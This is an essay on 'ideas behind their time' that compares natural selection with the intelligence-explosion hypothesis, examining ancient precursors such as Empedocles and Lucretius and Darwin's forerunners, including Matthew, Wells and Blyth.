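# Ideas that look obvious only in hindsight: natural selection, the intelligence explosion and what late ideas teach forecasters

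## What does it mean to say that an idea could have come earlier?

Some scientific theories rest on facts that people had known for centuries before anyone worked the theory out. Natural selection is the usual example. Farmers and naturalists had long known that offspring resemble their parents, that animals in one litter differ and that many young creatures die before they breed. Yet the theory became part of biology only after 1858, when the Linnean Society of London heard papers by Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace. Whether such ideas could have come earlier interests forecasters as well as historians, because if people overlooked an available idea for two thousand years, they may be overlooking others now.

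The best-known testimony that natural selection was an obvious idea comes from the zoologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's friend and defender. In *On the Reception of the Origin of Species* (1887), he recalled his reaction on first mastering the central idea of Darwin's book: "How extremely stupid not to have thought of that!" He wrote that variability, the struggle for existence and adaptation were "notorious enough", but that none of his circle had suspected they led to the origin of species. In *How Extremely Stupid*, the historian Joe Cain traced the remark to Huxley's essay and found no earlier printed use of it, so it is a memory written down twenty-eight years after the event.

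Before 1858, however, Huxley had declined to believe that species change at all, because the evidence seemed to him insufficient and nobody had proposed an adequate cause. Looking back in the same essay, he still thought no other conclusion had been justifiable at the time. This is compatible with his other judgement, since evolution (the change of species over time) and natural selection (one cause of that change) are separate claims, and Huxley had missed the second. Robert J. Richards, in *Darwin's theory of natural selection and its moral purpose* (2009), calls the remark "famous but puzzling" and notes that Huxley already knew the views of earlier evolutionists.

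In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who led what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, compared natural selection with the intelligence explosion, an idea that the statistician I. J. Good stated clearly only in 1965. Muehlhauser asked whether Democritus, the Greek atomist born in the fifth century BC, could have predicted an intelligence explosion. He marked his answer as speculation, but it is worth examining because it makes explicit an inference that people often make about late ideas without noticing.

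### The two theories

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that leave more offspring become more common over generations. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: members of a species vary, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, takes these as the standard summary. The entry *Natural Selection* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the process with Darwin's example of wolves. Longer-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and so raise more pups. The pups inherit the long legs, and long legs spread. Darwin went further and claimed that many rounds of this process, working on different traits, could turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye and produce new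 species.

The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that machines able to design better machines would start a self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence far beyond the human level. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lays out this reasoning as a repeated loop. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) focused on the outcome, defining the explosion as a chain of events leading "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and twenty co-authors, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), define it by speed instead, as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of progress in AI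 into months or less. Many researchers reject the hypothesis, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

### Muehlhauser's argument

There is a short argument that the Greeks could have discovered natural selection, though they didn't. Natural selection follows necessarily from heredity, variation and selection, and the Greeks had plenty of evidence for all three. They also had thinkers willing to reason from first principles about what the world consists of, which is how the atomists arrived at indivisible bodies moving in empty space.

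The argument about the intelligence explosion needs more steps. It starts from physicalism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. This implies that human intelligence comes from the workings of the body. If scientific progress continues, investigators will eventually understand those workings; Greek anatomists such as Herophilus and Erasistratus were already tracing nerves and blood vessels. Once people understand how intelligence works, they can improve it. They can then use the improved intelligence to improve intelligence further, and nothing suggests that humans are near the upper limit. Muehlhauser concluded that the hypothesis follows from physicalism and scientific progress "and not much else".

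He did allow that the Greeks may have been unable to imagine intelligence outside a skull, running on a faster and more dependable material that its builders could expand at will, and he thought this might explain why Good's paper could only come after the computer. This is a large concession, because much of the force of the modern hypothesis comes from properties that brains lack. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, points out in its summary of the paper by Hinton and his co-authors that AI systems can be copied and run in parallel, so automating the work of a few thousand researchers could add the equivalent of millions. An Athenian who imagined wiser parents raising wiser children would have had the idea of a feedback loop, but each cycle would have taken a generation.

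### Stating, supporting, accepting and using an idea

Saying that the Greeks could have "had" natural selection may mean only that one of them could have put it into words, which is a low standard. The historian of science W. C. Dampier says that some Greek philosophers knew the idea of evolution, but that they were only guessing (UEfAP, a site for students of academic English, reprints the extract as *Evolution and Natural Selection*).

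Giving good reasons for an idea is harder than thinking of it. Huxley suspected that some German biologists kept quiet about the *Origin* in 1860 because they already believed in evolution on purely philosophical grounds, and disliked being offered evidence for a belief they had reached without it. They were right about evolution, but Huxley thought their reasons were insufficient. The philosopher Chris Stephens makes the same distinction in a comment on the Daily Nous post *Philosophical Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), where he says that thinking of an empirical idea and finding the evidence for it are different achievements.

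Acceptance can lag behind both. In 1855 Wallace published a powerful essay on the appearance of new species. When Huxley reread it three decades later, he was astonished at how little impression it had made. He also thought that a general council of scientists would have condemned Darwin's supporters by an overwhelming majority in 1860 and decided the opposite in 1887. The idea of an intelligence explosion has also been slow to gain acceptance. On 3 October 2026 Hinton wrote that the idea was old but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe an intelligence explosion could happen soon (reported by Dong Jing, 2026, for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn).

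The last step is to use the idea, or to build the thing it describes. Biologists used natural selection as a working hypothesis, to see what it would explain. For the intelligence explosion, this step is the explosion itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that some version of the loop already runs, since AI companies report that AI speeds up their own research. An explosion driven by software alone would require the loop to keep accelerating progress without growth in computing power or the number of human researchers.

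The length of a delay depends on which of these achievements we date. Darwin had his theory in 1838 and made it public twenty years later, and most biologists accepted evolution after that. Anyone who says an idea came two thousand years late should specify whether they mean the statement of the idea or the case for it.

### Ahead of, of and behind their time

The economist Alex Tabarrok offered terms for such delays in *Ideas Behind Their Time*, a 2010 post on his blog Marginal Revolution. Ideas ahead of their time come before anyone can carry them out, like the analytical engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s and never finished. Ideas of their time are "in the air", and several people often reach them at once, as happened with calculus and the telephone. Ideas behind their time are those people could have discovered much earlier. Tabarrok's examples include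 experimental economics, which he thought Adam Smith could have invented, and the randomised trial, which he could imagine Aristotle recommending. The flying shuttle, a device of 1733 that made weaving far more productive, seems to be a clear example. The historian Anton Howes, quoted in a kottke.org piece also titled *Ideas Behind Their Time*, observes that it needed no new materials or special science.

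Tabarrok classed evolution as an idea of its time, which is in tension with Muehlhauser's view. Darwin and Wallace reached natural selection independently within twenty years of each other, a coincidence that needs explaining if every premise had been available since Democritus. The natural explanation is that something they needed had only recently become available. But the coincidence doesn't settle the matter, because two people may also find an old, neglected idea at the same time if a new controversy has just prompted people to look.

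In the sense the Daily Nous post treats as useful, an idea could have come earlier if one could reasonably have expected it from particular kinds of people in a particular culture at a particular time. In a looser sense, almost any philosophical idea was possible at any date, since thinking of it required no technology. The post's main example is the Gettier problem. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that a belief can be true and well justified without being knowledge, as when someone reads the correct time off a stopped clock. Such cases challenge a definition of knowledge that goes back to Plato, and they seem to need no later discovery, which would make them about 2,300 years late. The first reader to comment replied that examples exist from as early as 770 CE, so part of the delay may have been because European philosophers hadn't read them.

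Tabarrok has also grown more cautious. In *Ideas Behind Their Time: Part Two* (2026), he acknowledged that closer study sometimes turns up a missing precursor, and that ideas that really could have come much earlier are rare. The judgment that an idea was "behind its time" is therefore provisional until someone has looked for a hidden prerequisite, meaning a fact, concept, tool or material without which nobody could have reached the idea.

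### Four checks

Muehlhauser reasons that since the conclusion follows from the premises, and the Greeks had evidence for the premises, they could have drawn the conclusion. Four questions test whether this inference holds in a given case.

1. Premises: did the same people hold all of them?
2. Inference: does the conclusion follow from them?
3. Evidence: did the evidence of the day favour the idea over its rivals?
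4. Motive: did anyone have a reason to pursue the idea and to record it?

The premises check matters because the Greeks could collectively know everything an argument required without any one of them being able to make it. A goat breeder, an anatomist in Alexandria and an atomist philosopher, for example, might each know only part of it. Someone can also have evidence for a premise without holding it. Muehlhauser's second argument depends on expecting inquiry to keep accumulating results until it explains the mind, and an ancient physicalist might never have considered whether it would.

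The inference check turns up a surprise even for natural selection, since Lewontin's three conditions do not guarantee change. Take a gene with two versions, A and a, of which each animal carries two copies. Let p be the share of A in the population and q the share of a, and let the three values of w stand for the reproductive success of animals with each combination. The share of A in the next generation is then

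p′ = (w_AA·p² + w_Aa·pq) / (w_AA·p² + 2·w_Aa·pq + w_aa·q²)

Suppose both versions start at a frequency of one half, and animals with one copy of each do best, so that w_Aa is 1 while w_AA and w_aa are both 0.8. The numerator is then 0.45 and the denominator 0.9, so p′ is again one half. The animals vary, inherit their genes and differ in success, yet the frequencies don't change. A population can also change without meeting all the conditions. Godfrey-Smith describes two types that leave equal numbers of offspring, which fails the condition about offspring numbers, but one type breeds faster and therefore spreads.

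These exceptions barely weaken Muehlhauser's argument, since the three conditions usually do produce change. The bigger problem is getting from a herd whose legs grow longer to Darwin's claim about eyes and species. For that, one must also believe that useful variation keeps appearing, that no fixed boundary stops one species from becoming another, and that the Earth is old enough. Heredity, variation and selection imply none of this, so a Greek could have accepted all three and still consistently believed that goats would never become anything else.

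The other argument has a gap in much the same place. Physicalism and continued progress make it plausible that minds better than ours are possible, but they do not show that each improvement makes the next one easier to reach. If every gain takes more effort than the last and yields less, the loop slows down. According to Dong, the paper by Hinton and his co-authors treats this as a matter of measurement, using a quantity r for the returns to research effort. The loop speeds up when r is greater than 1, and historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of roughly 1.2 to 1.9. Whether or not those estimates are right, the "not much else" in the argument includes the value of r, which nobody could have derived from the premise that everything is atoms and void.

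Huxley's doubts before 1858 show why the evidence check has to be separate from the inference check. He asked both creationists and evolutionists for "some particle of evidence" and got too little from either. A person in that position who rejects a true theory has made no error of reasoning. We should compare the theory with its rivals as they looked then, without using later knowledge of which one won.

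Motive is the hardest of the four to establish, because people leave no record of thoughts they had no reason to write down. Several people in antiquity may have thought of natural selection, considered it a curiosity and dropped it. Tabarrok also noticed a deterrent specific to late ideas, which is that anyone who proposes one must explain why, if it is so good, nobody has done it before. Someone whose proposal depends on last year's discovery can point to that discovery.

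A case can pass one check and fail another. Suppose two people share a flat. One has seen a notice that the water will be off on Tuesday morning, and the other knows that guests are coming then. It follows immediately from these two facts that they should fill some jugs on Monday night, so the case passes the inference check. But it fails the premises check, because neither person knows both facts. When the tap is dry on Tuesday, each will find the conclusion obvious. Now suppose that one of them had known both facts, but that the water company had posted five such notices that year without once cutting the supply. The case would then pass the premises check but fail on evidence, because the earlier notices made it reasonable to leave the jugs empty, even though the water did go off this time.

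## How close did the ancient atomists come to natural selection?

Some scholars think that one of the ancient Greeks found natural selection, although Muehlhauser assumed that they all missed it. The historian of philosophy David Furley credited Empedocles, a Sicilian philosopher and poet of the fifth century BC, with the first known statement of natural selection by survival of the fittest. In *A theory of natural selection, 5th century BC*, the anthropologist Ed Hagen (2019) recalled how struck he was to find the idea in Aristotle. Their case depends on a few short passages, and the Roman poet Lucretius is the only atomist who wrote any of them.

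### Creatures assembled by chance

Empedocles held that everything consists of four "roots" (earth, air, fire and water), which a force called Love joins and a force called Strife separates. His poem survives only in fragments, and *Empedocles*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes several of them in translation. In these fragments, animals begin as separate body parts. Faces sprout from the earth without necks, arms wander without shoulders, and eyes roam without brows. The parts then join in random combinations, including cattle with human faces and people with the heads of cattle.

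Later writers are the main source for what happened next. Most of the creatures died, but a few survived and eventually bred. Simplicius, who wrote commentaries on Aristotle in the sixth century AD, explained that the survivors' parts met one another's needs: teeth cut and ground the food, the stomach digested it and the liver turned it into blood. A human head kept a human body alive, but an ox with a human head perished because the parts did not fit. The classicist David Sedley quotes this passage in *Lucretius and the New Empedocles* (2003). Scholars disagree about whether the monsters belong to our own world's past or to an opposite phase of a repeating cosmic cycle. Sedley is convinced that they belong to our world.

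Empedocles used chance to explain only part of how animals arose, however. He had the goddess Aphrodite design the eye, much as a traveller prepares a lantern for a stormy night. Darwin later tried to explain how the same organ could have originated gradually. In his 2009 lecture *Socrates vs Darwin*, Sedley compared Empedocles with modern advocates of intelligent design, who accept some natural selection but bring in a designer for parts they think chance could not produce. In *Creationism and Its Critics in Antiquity*, Sedley suggests that Love (Aphrodite) even planned which animals would emerge, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

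Sedley thinks Empedocles took the centaurs and minotaurs of myth as a half-historical record of extinct species. Fossils were better evidence. Greece is rich in them, and people kept digging up enormous bones, which they usually identified as the remains of heroes such as Orestes or Ajax. Sedley conjectures that the Greeks did not understand how objects sink into the soil over centuries, so they assumed that somebody had buried the bones on purpose. Skeletons were too common on Samos for that explanation, so people there told of the Neades, a race of noisy beasts that the earth had swallowed.

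### Aristotle's reply

Aristotle discussed the theory about a century later, in the second book of his *Physics* (*Book 2*, hosted by the University of South Florida). He first gave a good account of his opponents' case. Rain falls because vapour rises, cools and turns to water. The corn grows as a result, but the rain does not fall in order to make it grow. Perhaps front teeth likewise came up sharp and back teeth broad without any purpose. Creatures whose parts all happened to come together as if for a purpose survived, while the others "perished and continue to perish".

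The words "continue to perish" mean that Empedocles thought the process was still going on. Sedley suggests that Empedocles had in mind the monstrous births that people still reported. Biologists would call the death of malformed young selection too, but this kind of selection keeps a species as it is rather than transforming it. If a calf is born with two heads and dies, the herd goes on producing ordinary cattle.

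Aristotle's main objection was that natural things are too regular to be due to chance. Teeth, for example, always or nearly always come up in the same arrangement. People would call frequent rain in summer a coincidence, but nobody says that of frequent rain in winter, when it is normal. Aristotle held that natural things are either coincidences or for the sake of an end, so he concluded that teeth must be for an end.

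This is a very good argument against the view that chance arranges every animal afresh. If each of an adult's 32 teeth had an even chance of being sharp or flat, any particular arrangement would appear in about one mouth in 4.3 billion (2 to the power of 32). But Empedocles needed chance only at the beginning, when the first workable creature formed. If its descendants inherited its teeth, their teeth would be as regular as Aristotle observed.

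Aristotle came close to considering this answer. He objected that seed must have come before whole animals, and that if chance ruled, anything might have come from the seeds. Empedocles, as far as we know, had no account of why a chance assembly of limbs should breed true. He could say from experience that animals do breed true, but that would assume the regularity Aristotle wanted him to explain. Aristotle also asked whether there had once been vines with the heads of olives, as there should have been if plants had arisen in the same way. He thought the suggestion absurd, and no one knew of such a plant.

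The weak step in Aristotle's argument is that it allows only coincidence or purpose. He had just described rain as the necessary result of cooling vapour, which suggests that something can be regular without having a purpose. (Scholars still dispute whether he thought winter rain had one.) A long history of selection, with inheritance preserving the results, is another possibility, but nobody had described it to him in a believable form. On the evidence of the time, he had good grounds for rejecting Empedocles but much weaker grounds for concluding that teeth have a purpose.

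In *The Failure of Evolutionary Thinking in Antiquity* (2016), Devin Henry argues that the ancients generally saw only two explanations for the parts of animals, design and blind chance, and that Empedocles relied so much on chance that later thinkers did not take him seriously. Darwin knew Empedocles's theory only at second hand. He mentioned it in a footnote to the fourth edition of the *Origin* after a reader told him about it, but Sedley notes that he credited it to Aristotle, who had thought it ridiculous.

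### Epicurus and Lucretius

No comparable text survives from Democritus, the atomist in Muehlhauser's question. In the *Physics*, Aristotle criticizes people who attribute the heavens to chance but deny that chance produces animals and plants. They argued that a given seed always produces a particular kind of thing, such as an olive or a man. Commentators have usually taken these people to be Democritus and his followers. If the commentators are right, the early atomists had noticed inheritance, one of the conditions for natural selection, but treated it as a reason to deny that chance produces living things.

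Epicurus revived atomism in Athens around 300 BC. Simplicius listed the Epicureans among those who shared Empedocles's view of how animals arose, but Plutarch reported that they laughed at Empedocles's man-headed cattle. Sedley infers that Epicurus kept the idea that the fit survived but dropped the hybrids. No detailed account by Epicurus survives, so the best source is Lucretius, who put Epicurean physics into Latin verse in the first century BC.

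In the prose translation *Munro's Lucretius Book V*, the young earth bears plants first, then birds, and then people, who grow in wombs rooted in the soil. It also produces monsters (from line 837). Some have no feet or hands, others have no mouth or eyes, and some cannot move because their limbs are stuck to their bodies. They die without offspring because they cannot find food, grow up or mate.

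From line 855, Lucretius says that many races of animals must have died out, and that craft, courage or speed has protected each surviving race "from the beginning of its existence". Lions survived through courage, foxes through cunning and stags through flight. Dogs, sheep, cattle and beasts of burden survived because people looked after them in return for their usefulness. Animals with none of these advantages fell prey to the others until their kind died out.

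The two passages describe different processes. In the second, a whole group dies out, which Munro calls a "kind" and William Ellery Leonard, in his verse translation of *De Rerum Natura* (1916), calls a "stock". Sedley reads the monsters as badly made members of a kind whose well-made members survived and multiplied. That process is closer to Darwin's natural selection, in which individuals of the same species differ and some leave more offspring.

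Sedley also thinks that Lucretius's lines on domestic animals imitate a lost passage of Empedocles. Lucretius hardly ever put two compound adjectives close together, while Empedocles did so constantly. A papyrus of Empedocles published in the late 1990s confirmed that Lucretius was imitating him in one passage with such a pair. The lines on domestic animals contain another pair, "light-sleeping" dogs and "wool-bearing" flocks. If Sedley is right, Empedocles too wrote of species surviving because they were useful to people. The inference is clever, but Sedley calls his overall result "very provisional".

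Immediately after the lines on extinction, Lucretius denies that centaurs ever existed. He argues that a horse is in its prime at three, when a boy may still be crying for milk in his sleep, so the two halves of a centaur could never have matured together. He adds that plants of different sorts do not grow into one another, and that all things "preserve their distinctive differences according to a fixed law of nature". Lucretius therefore treats inheritance as a barrier between species. When he writes that "time changes the nature of the whole world", he is explaining why the earth, like a woman past childbearing, no longer bears what it once did.

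For this reason Gordon Campbell, who wrote a commentary on these lines, denies that Lucretius was an evolutionist in Darwin's sense. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *Lucretius on Creation and Evolution* (2004), he thinks that in the poem unworkable forms die out but workable species are complete from the moment they arise. Campbell makes one exception for humans, who begin as solitary wanderers and later form communities, where cooperation protects them as courage protects lions. Lucretius adds that fire made human bodies less able to bear the cold, but he attributes this to a softer way of life and does not suggest that some people left more children than others.

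### Weeding out and gradual change

The ancient accounts only partly meet Lewontin's three conditions. In them, creatures vary, animals breed their own kind, as cattle breed cattle, and some leave no offspring because of how they are built. But neither poet describes small differences that parents pass on, such as the longer legs of Darwin's wolves. Lucretius's stags have been fast from the start, and he never asks whether the fastest of them have faster young.

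Selection soon stops changing a species unless reproduction keeps supplying new heritable differences. Suppose the young earth produces a hundred kinds of animal and ninety of them cannot feed themselves. Before long only ten kinds remain, exactly as they were when they came out of the ground. Selection then has nothing left to act on except the occasional malformed birth.

This also means that a good animal must arise almost entirely by luck. Suppose a workable stag needs twenty features, each with a one in ten chance of turning out right. If all twenty must come right together, it will take 10²⁰ attempts on average. If offspring keep whatever has already come right, each feature takes about ten attempts and the whole stag about two hundred. The second figure assumes that every feature is useful by itself, which is often false, but the gap is so large that the point holds even after a good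 deal of correction. Empedocles and Lucretius had only the first method, though Empedocles made it easier by starting with finished organs. Sedley says that the atomists made up for the long odds with scale, since they believed that random causes operated endlessly in an infinite universe.

The blog post *Did Lucretius Foresee Natural Selection?* (2017) finds a precursor to natural selection in lines it quotes from Book I, where atoms collide for endless ages, combining in one way after another, until they fall into the patterns that make up our world. Some patterns last longer than others, but they don't have offspring that resemble them, so a slightly better pattern doesn't improve the ones that come after it.

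Modern verdicts differ partly because people mean different things by natural selection. Furley and Hagen are right to find it in Empedocles if it means only that the unfit die and the fit remain. But Empedocles did not have Darwin's explanation of how species change and acquire their adaptations, and in that sense a reviewer of Sedley's book in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, *Creationism and Its Critics In Antiquity* (2009), could reasonably write that classical antiquity did not know the theory. The centenary article *Natural Selection before Darwin* (1958) took the middle position that the Greeks and Romans had anticipated the doctrine in important particulars "though not in all".

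The chapter *Foresight* goes much further, finding a theory of evolution like Darwin's, with branching lineages, in the Empedocles papyrus. The lines Sedley quotes from the papyrus give this reading little support, since they list beasts, people and plants with no mention of one coming from another. John Wilkins (2016) warns that a determined reader can find precursors for nearly every idea. His example is the palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn, who in the 1890s wanted to play down Darwin's originality and found natural selection among the early Greeks.

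The Epicureans may also have had no reason to take the theory further. As Campbell reads him, Lucretius wanted to show that living things arose from chance and necessity and owed nothing to God. For that, he only needed to say that the earth once produced all sorts of creatures and the failures died. He did not need to ask how one species might turn into another, and he thought a law of nature prevented such a change.

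Meanwhile the case for design kept improving. Galen, the leading medical writer of the second century AD, went through the human body part by part and argued that nobody could have improved on the hand. The Stoics, rivals of the Epicureans, pointed to Archimedes' mechanical model of the heavens. They said that even the natives of Britain would see that an intelligent being had made it, so nobody should doubt the same of the heavens themselves. Sedley concludes that until Darwin, belief in a creator was "the intelligent option to choose".

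### Was atomism a successful prediction?

Muehlhauser used atomism to show how much Greek thinkers could discover from first principles. If they could work out that matter consists of atoms, natural selection might seem easy to work out too. The strength of this comparison depends on how they arrived at atoms and how much they got right.

Empedocles and the atomists were responding to the philosopher Parmenides, who argued that real change is impossible because nothing can come from nothing. Empedocles answered that permanent roots combine and separate. The atomists gave a similar answer, but instead of roots they proposed an unlimited number of tiny, unchanging bodies of different shapes and sizes, moving in empty space. Lucretius, in *On the Nature of Things*, calls these bodies "seeds" and "first bodies".

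They also argued from division, as Aristotle reports in another work. Suppose a body has been divided at every point where it can be divided. If the remaining pieces have any size, the division is not complete. If they have no size, no number of them could add up to the original body. The atomists concluded that division must stop at bodies that cannot be cut. Aristotle replied that a thing may be divisible at any point you choose without being divisible at all of them at once. His reply is a good one, but it doesn't settle whether atoms exist.

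Lucretius added the observations that a ring wears thin on the finger and wet clothes dry in the sun, though nobody sees the gold or the water leave. He also noted that water seeps through rock and that a ball of wool weighs less than a ball of lead of the same size, and he took both as signs of empty space inside things. These are sensible arguments for particles too small to see, but they don't show that the particles are indivisible. Someone who believed in continuous matter could explain the thinning ring just as well by the loss of smaller and smaller bits.

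In the fourth book of the *Physics*, Aristotle argued that empty space is impossible. He held that a falling body moves faster through a thinner medium, in proportion to its thinness. If speed is v, weight is W and the density of the medium is ρ, his rule amounts to v = kW/ρ, where k is a constant. In a void ρ is zero, so the body would arrive the moment it set out. The reasoning is valid but the rule is wrong, since water is roughly 800 times as dense as air and a stone does not take 800 times as long to fall through it.

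Aristotle had two further objections to the void, and in both he correctly worked out what would happen in one. A moving body would have no reason to stop in one place rather than another, so it would go on for ever unless something got in its way. Heavy and light bodies would fall at the same speed, because there would be no medium for the heavier one to push through more easily. He rejected both results as absurd, which was reasonable at a time when nobody had ever watched anything move in a vacuum. Epicurus accepted that atoms move through the void at equal speeds, whatever their weight, and physicists later agreed with him.

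Critics of Muehlhauser's comparison object that atomism was one untestable guess among many and happened to be close to the truth. Greek thinkers had also proposed that everything comes from water, from air, from four elements, or from an infinitely divisible mixture. With so many theories, it is not very surprising that one was nearly right.

Lucretius offers several explanations for the phases of the moon. The first, which is correct, is that the moon shines by reflected sunlight and we see a changing share of its lit side. Another is that a new moon forms every day and perishes. Lucretius sees no reason to prefer one to the other, so quoting only the first would make him seem to know more about astronomy than he did.

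The charge goes too far if it means that the atomists had no reasons. They answered a real problem, drew consequences from their answer and looked for everyday facts to support it. They were right that matter comes in tiny units, that there is empty space between them and that a few sorts of unit can make up many different things. But they also believed that atoms could never be split, that some had hooks and that the soul consists of especially fine ones, and Epicurus thought the sun was about as big as it looks. Nineteenth-century chemists accepted atoms because substances combine in fixed proportions by weight, which no Greek had measured. Atomism was a reasoned guess, and we can learn little from its success about whether the same method would have worked for natural selection.

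### Aristarchus and the missing parallax

Greek astronomers offer a more instructive comparison, because they rejected a true theory that someone had worked out how to test. According to Archimedes, Aristarchus of Samos proposed in the third century BC that the earth goes round the sun. His reasons are lost, but he had estimated that the sun is several times as wide as the earth and may have thought it odd for the larger body to circle the smaller.

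If the earth moves, the stars should appear to shift over the course of a year, as nearby trees shift against distant hills when someone walks past. Astronomers call this shift parallax, and nobody in antiquity could see it. Aristotle had already used a similar argument against a moving earth. The earth could still be moving if the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible, and Archimedes reports that Aristarchus did place them at an immense distance.

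He was right. Over six months the nearest star shifts by about 1.5 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), while a sharp eye can barely separate two points 60 arcseconds apart. Friedrich Bessel needed a telescope to make the first reliable measurement of a star's parallax, which he published in 1838. An astronomer in 200 BC therefore had to choose between a stationary earth and a universe vastly larger than any observation required. Choosing the stationary earth was reasonable, although too few replies to Aristarchus survive for us to know how much they relied on parallax.

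Aristarchus's theory implied a definite observation that better instruments could one day make, but atomism implied no such observation. A believer in atoms and a believer in continuous matter could agree on everything they saw in a worn ring or drying clothes and still keep their opposing views.

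## What did Darwin and Wallace have that earlier naturalists lacked?

Between 1750 and 1835, at least five writers described how the better-adapted survive while others die. Most of them understood heredity far better than Empedocles and Lucretius had, but only one, the Scottish fruit grower Patrick Matthew, used selection to explain where new species come from. Comparing these writers with Darwin and Wallace helps to show which part of the theory was difficult, because they came much closer to it than any Greek did.

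### The forerunners

The French mathematician Pierre-Louis Moreau de Maupertuis wanted to weaken the argument that well-made animals prove there is a designer. Around 1750 he suggested that chance had produced a vast number of creatures, that most died because they could not meet their needs, and that today's species are the few that survived. The passage, which Arthur Lovejoy translated in *Some Eighteenth Century Evolutionist I*, adds little to Lucretius's account of the monsters.

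Maupertuis's work on heredity was new, however. Most anatomists then believed that every embryo had existed in miniature since the creation. Maupertuis traced extra fingers through several generations of a German family and found that both mothers and fathers passed them on. The trait became rarer as the family married people with ordinary hands, but it sometimes reappeared in remote descendants. Ready-made embryos could not explain this pattern, so he concluded that embryos form from particles that both parents contribute. In a 1751 passage quoted in *Pierre-Louis Moreau de Maupertuis on “Gene Theory”, Mutation, and Descent with Modification*, he added that repeated errors in arranging these particles might have produced even the most dissimilar species from a single pair.

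He therefore had the ideas of heritable variation, species change and the survival of the fit, but put them in separate books. In his account, errors produced new species, and selection explained only why the survivors were fit to live. He did not describe selection accumulating small errors in a useful direction.

James Hutton, the Edinburgh geologist famous for arguing that the earth is immensely old, came closer in 1794. He devoted a chapter to selection in a philosophical work of more than 2,000 pages. The geologist Paul Pearson drew attention to it in 2003. According to Innovations Report's *Setting the evolutionary record straight*, Hutton had bred plants and animals and distinguished "seminal variation", which offspring inherit, from differences caused by soil or climate. He argued that the least well-adapted individuals are the most likely to die, so each race keeps adapting to its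 surroundings even when they change.

But Hutton rejected the idea that one species could change into another. He thought species were created separately and that selection kept them suited to the places where they live. Plant Morphology's *James Hutton*, a page by a Harvard laboratory, credits him with a theory of transmutation, though the change it describes takes place within species. Hutton had the ideas of variation, heredity, selection and a very old earth, which suggests that the earth's age was not the only missing piece.

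William Charles Wells, a London physician, read a paper to the Royal Society in 1813 about a white woman with patches of dark skin. It came out in 1818, after his death, in a volume with his essays on dew and vision. Wells noted that farmers improve their animals by selection and thought nature did the same "with equal efficacy, though more slowly". He suggested that if a few early inhabitants of central Africa happened to resist the local diseases better than their neighbours, they would multiply while the others dwindled. He assumed the resistant people would be dark-skinned.

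Darwin quoted this passage in the historical sketch he added to the *Origin* (available on Darwin Online). He called it the earliest known recognition of natural selection, but noted that Wells applied the idea only to human races and certain traits. Darwin did not hear of the paper until 1865, and Plant Morphology's *William Charles Wells* concludes that it had little if any effect on evolutionary thought.

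*On naval timber and arboriculture*, Matthew's 1831 book, was about growing trees for warships. In its appendix, he described a law that keeps the lion strong, the hare swift and the fox cunning. Every species produces far more young than are needed to replace the dead, and the weaker ones fall "prematurely without reproducing". He then used the law to attack the hereditary nobility, who he thought had escaped it by keeping their estates in the family.

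Later in the appendix he complained that the botanists' classification had left him "floundering between species and variety", because under cultivation each shades into the other. Geologists had also found that the fossils of each epoch differ almost completely from those of the next. He reasoned that either there had been repeated miraculous creations or living things could change, and he thought change more likely. He suggested that descendants of the same parents, living in very different circumstances, might become separate species that could no longer breed together. He supposed that catastrophes had destroyed nearly all life several times, and that the survivors had spread into the empty places, adapted, and then stayed the same for "millions of ages". Within a few pages he had moved on to a diagram of a tree, apologising for its poor shading.

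The English naturalist Edward Blyth had many of the same materials and drew the opposite conclusion. His 1835 paper *An Attempt to Classify the "Varieties" of Animals* described how the strongest bull drives off its rivals and fathers all the calves, and how the animal best at finding food leaves more offspring that share its qualities. Blyth saw that breeders produce new varieties by the same means, and he used the phrase "struggle for existence". But he believed that the original form of a species was "unquestionably better adapted to its natural habits than any modification". He therefore thought that selection in the wild removed departures from the type, as Providence had intended, and that domestic breeds would soon return to their original form if people stopped managing them.

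### The difficult step

Hutton, Wells and Blyth all noticed that the unfit die, and understood that survivors pass on the qualities that saved them. None of them made the much harder claim that these everyday deaths explain why the world contains orchids, beetles and whales. The best reason to doubt that natural selection was obvious is that these three men took every step that looks simple in hindsight and still did not reach that conclusion.

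Blyth also reasoned carefully. If a species already suits its way of life as well as it can, nearly all changes are for the worse, and selection will remove them. Biologists now call this stabilising selection and think it is common. Reaching Darwin's conclusion also requires believing that conditions change or that species never fitted them perfectly.

The palaeontologist Olivier Rieppel, in *The History of Evolutionary Thought*, counts perfect adaptation among the assumptions Darwin had to overcome. He points out that a predator and its prey cannot both be perfectly adapted. Perfectly adapted antelopes would always escape, leaving the lions to starve, but perfectly adapted lions would always catch them. Earlier naturalists thought God had arranged a balance between the two species, while Darwin explained it by competition.

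### Did Darwin take the theory from Matthew?

In April 1860 Matthew sent long extracts from his book to the *Gardeners' Chronicle* to show that he had published the theory first. Darwin replied that Matthew had "anticipated by many years the explanation which I have offered", and apologised for his "entire ignorance" of the book, as The Victorian Web records. In a letter to Lyell, reprinted in *Darwin and Modern Science* (2016), he called it "a complete but not developed anticipation". He also acknowledged Matthew in later editions of the *Origin*. Matthew began calling himself the discoverer of natural selection on his title pages, but when Darwin learned about Wells, he wrote that "poor old Patrick Matthew, is not the first".

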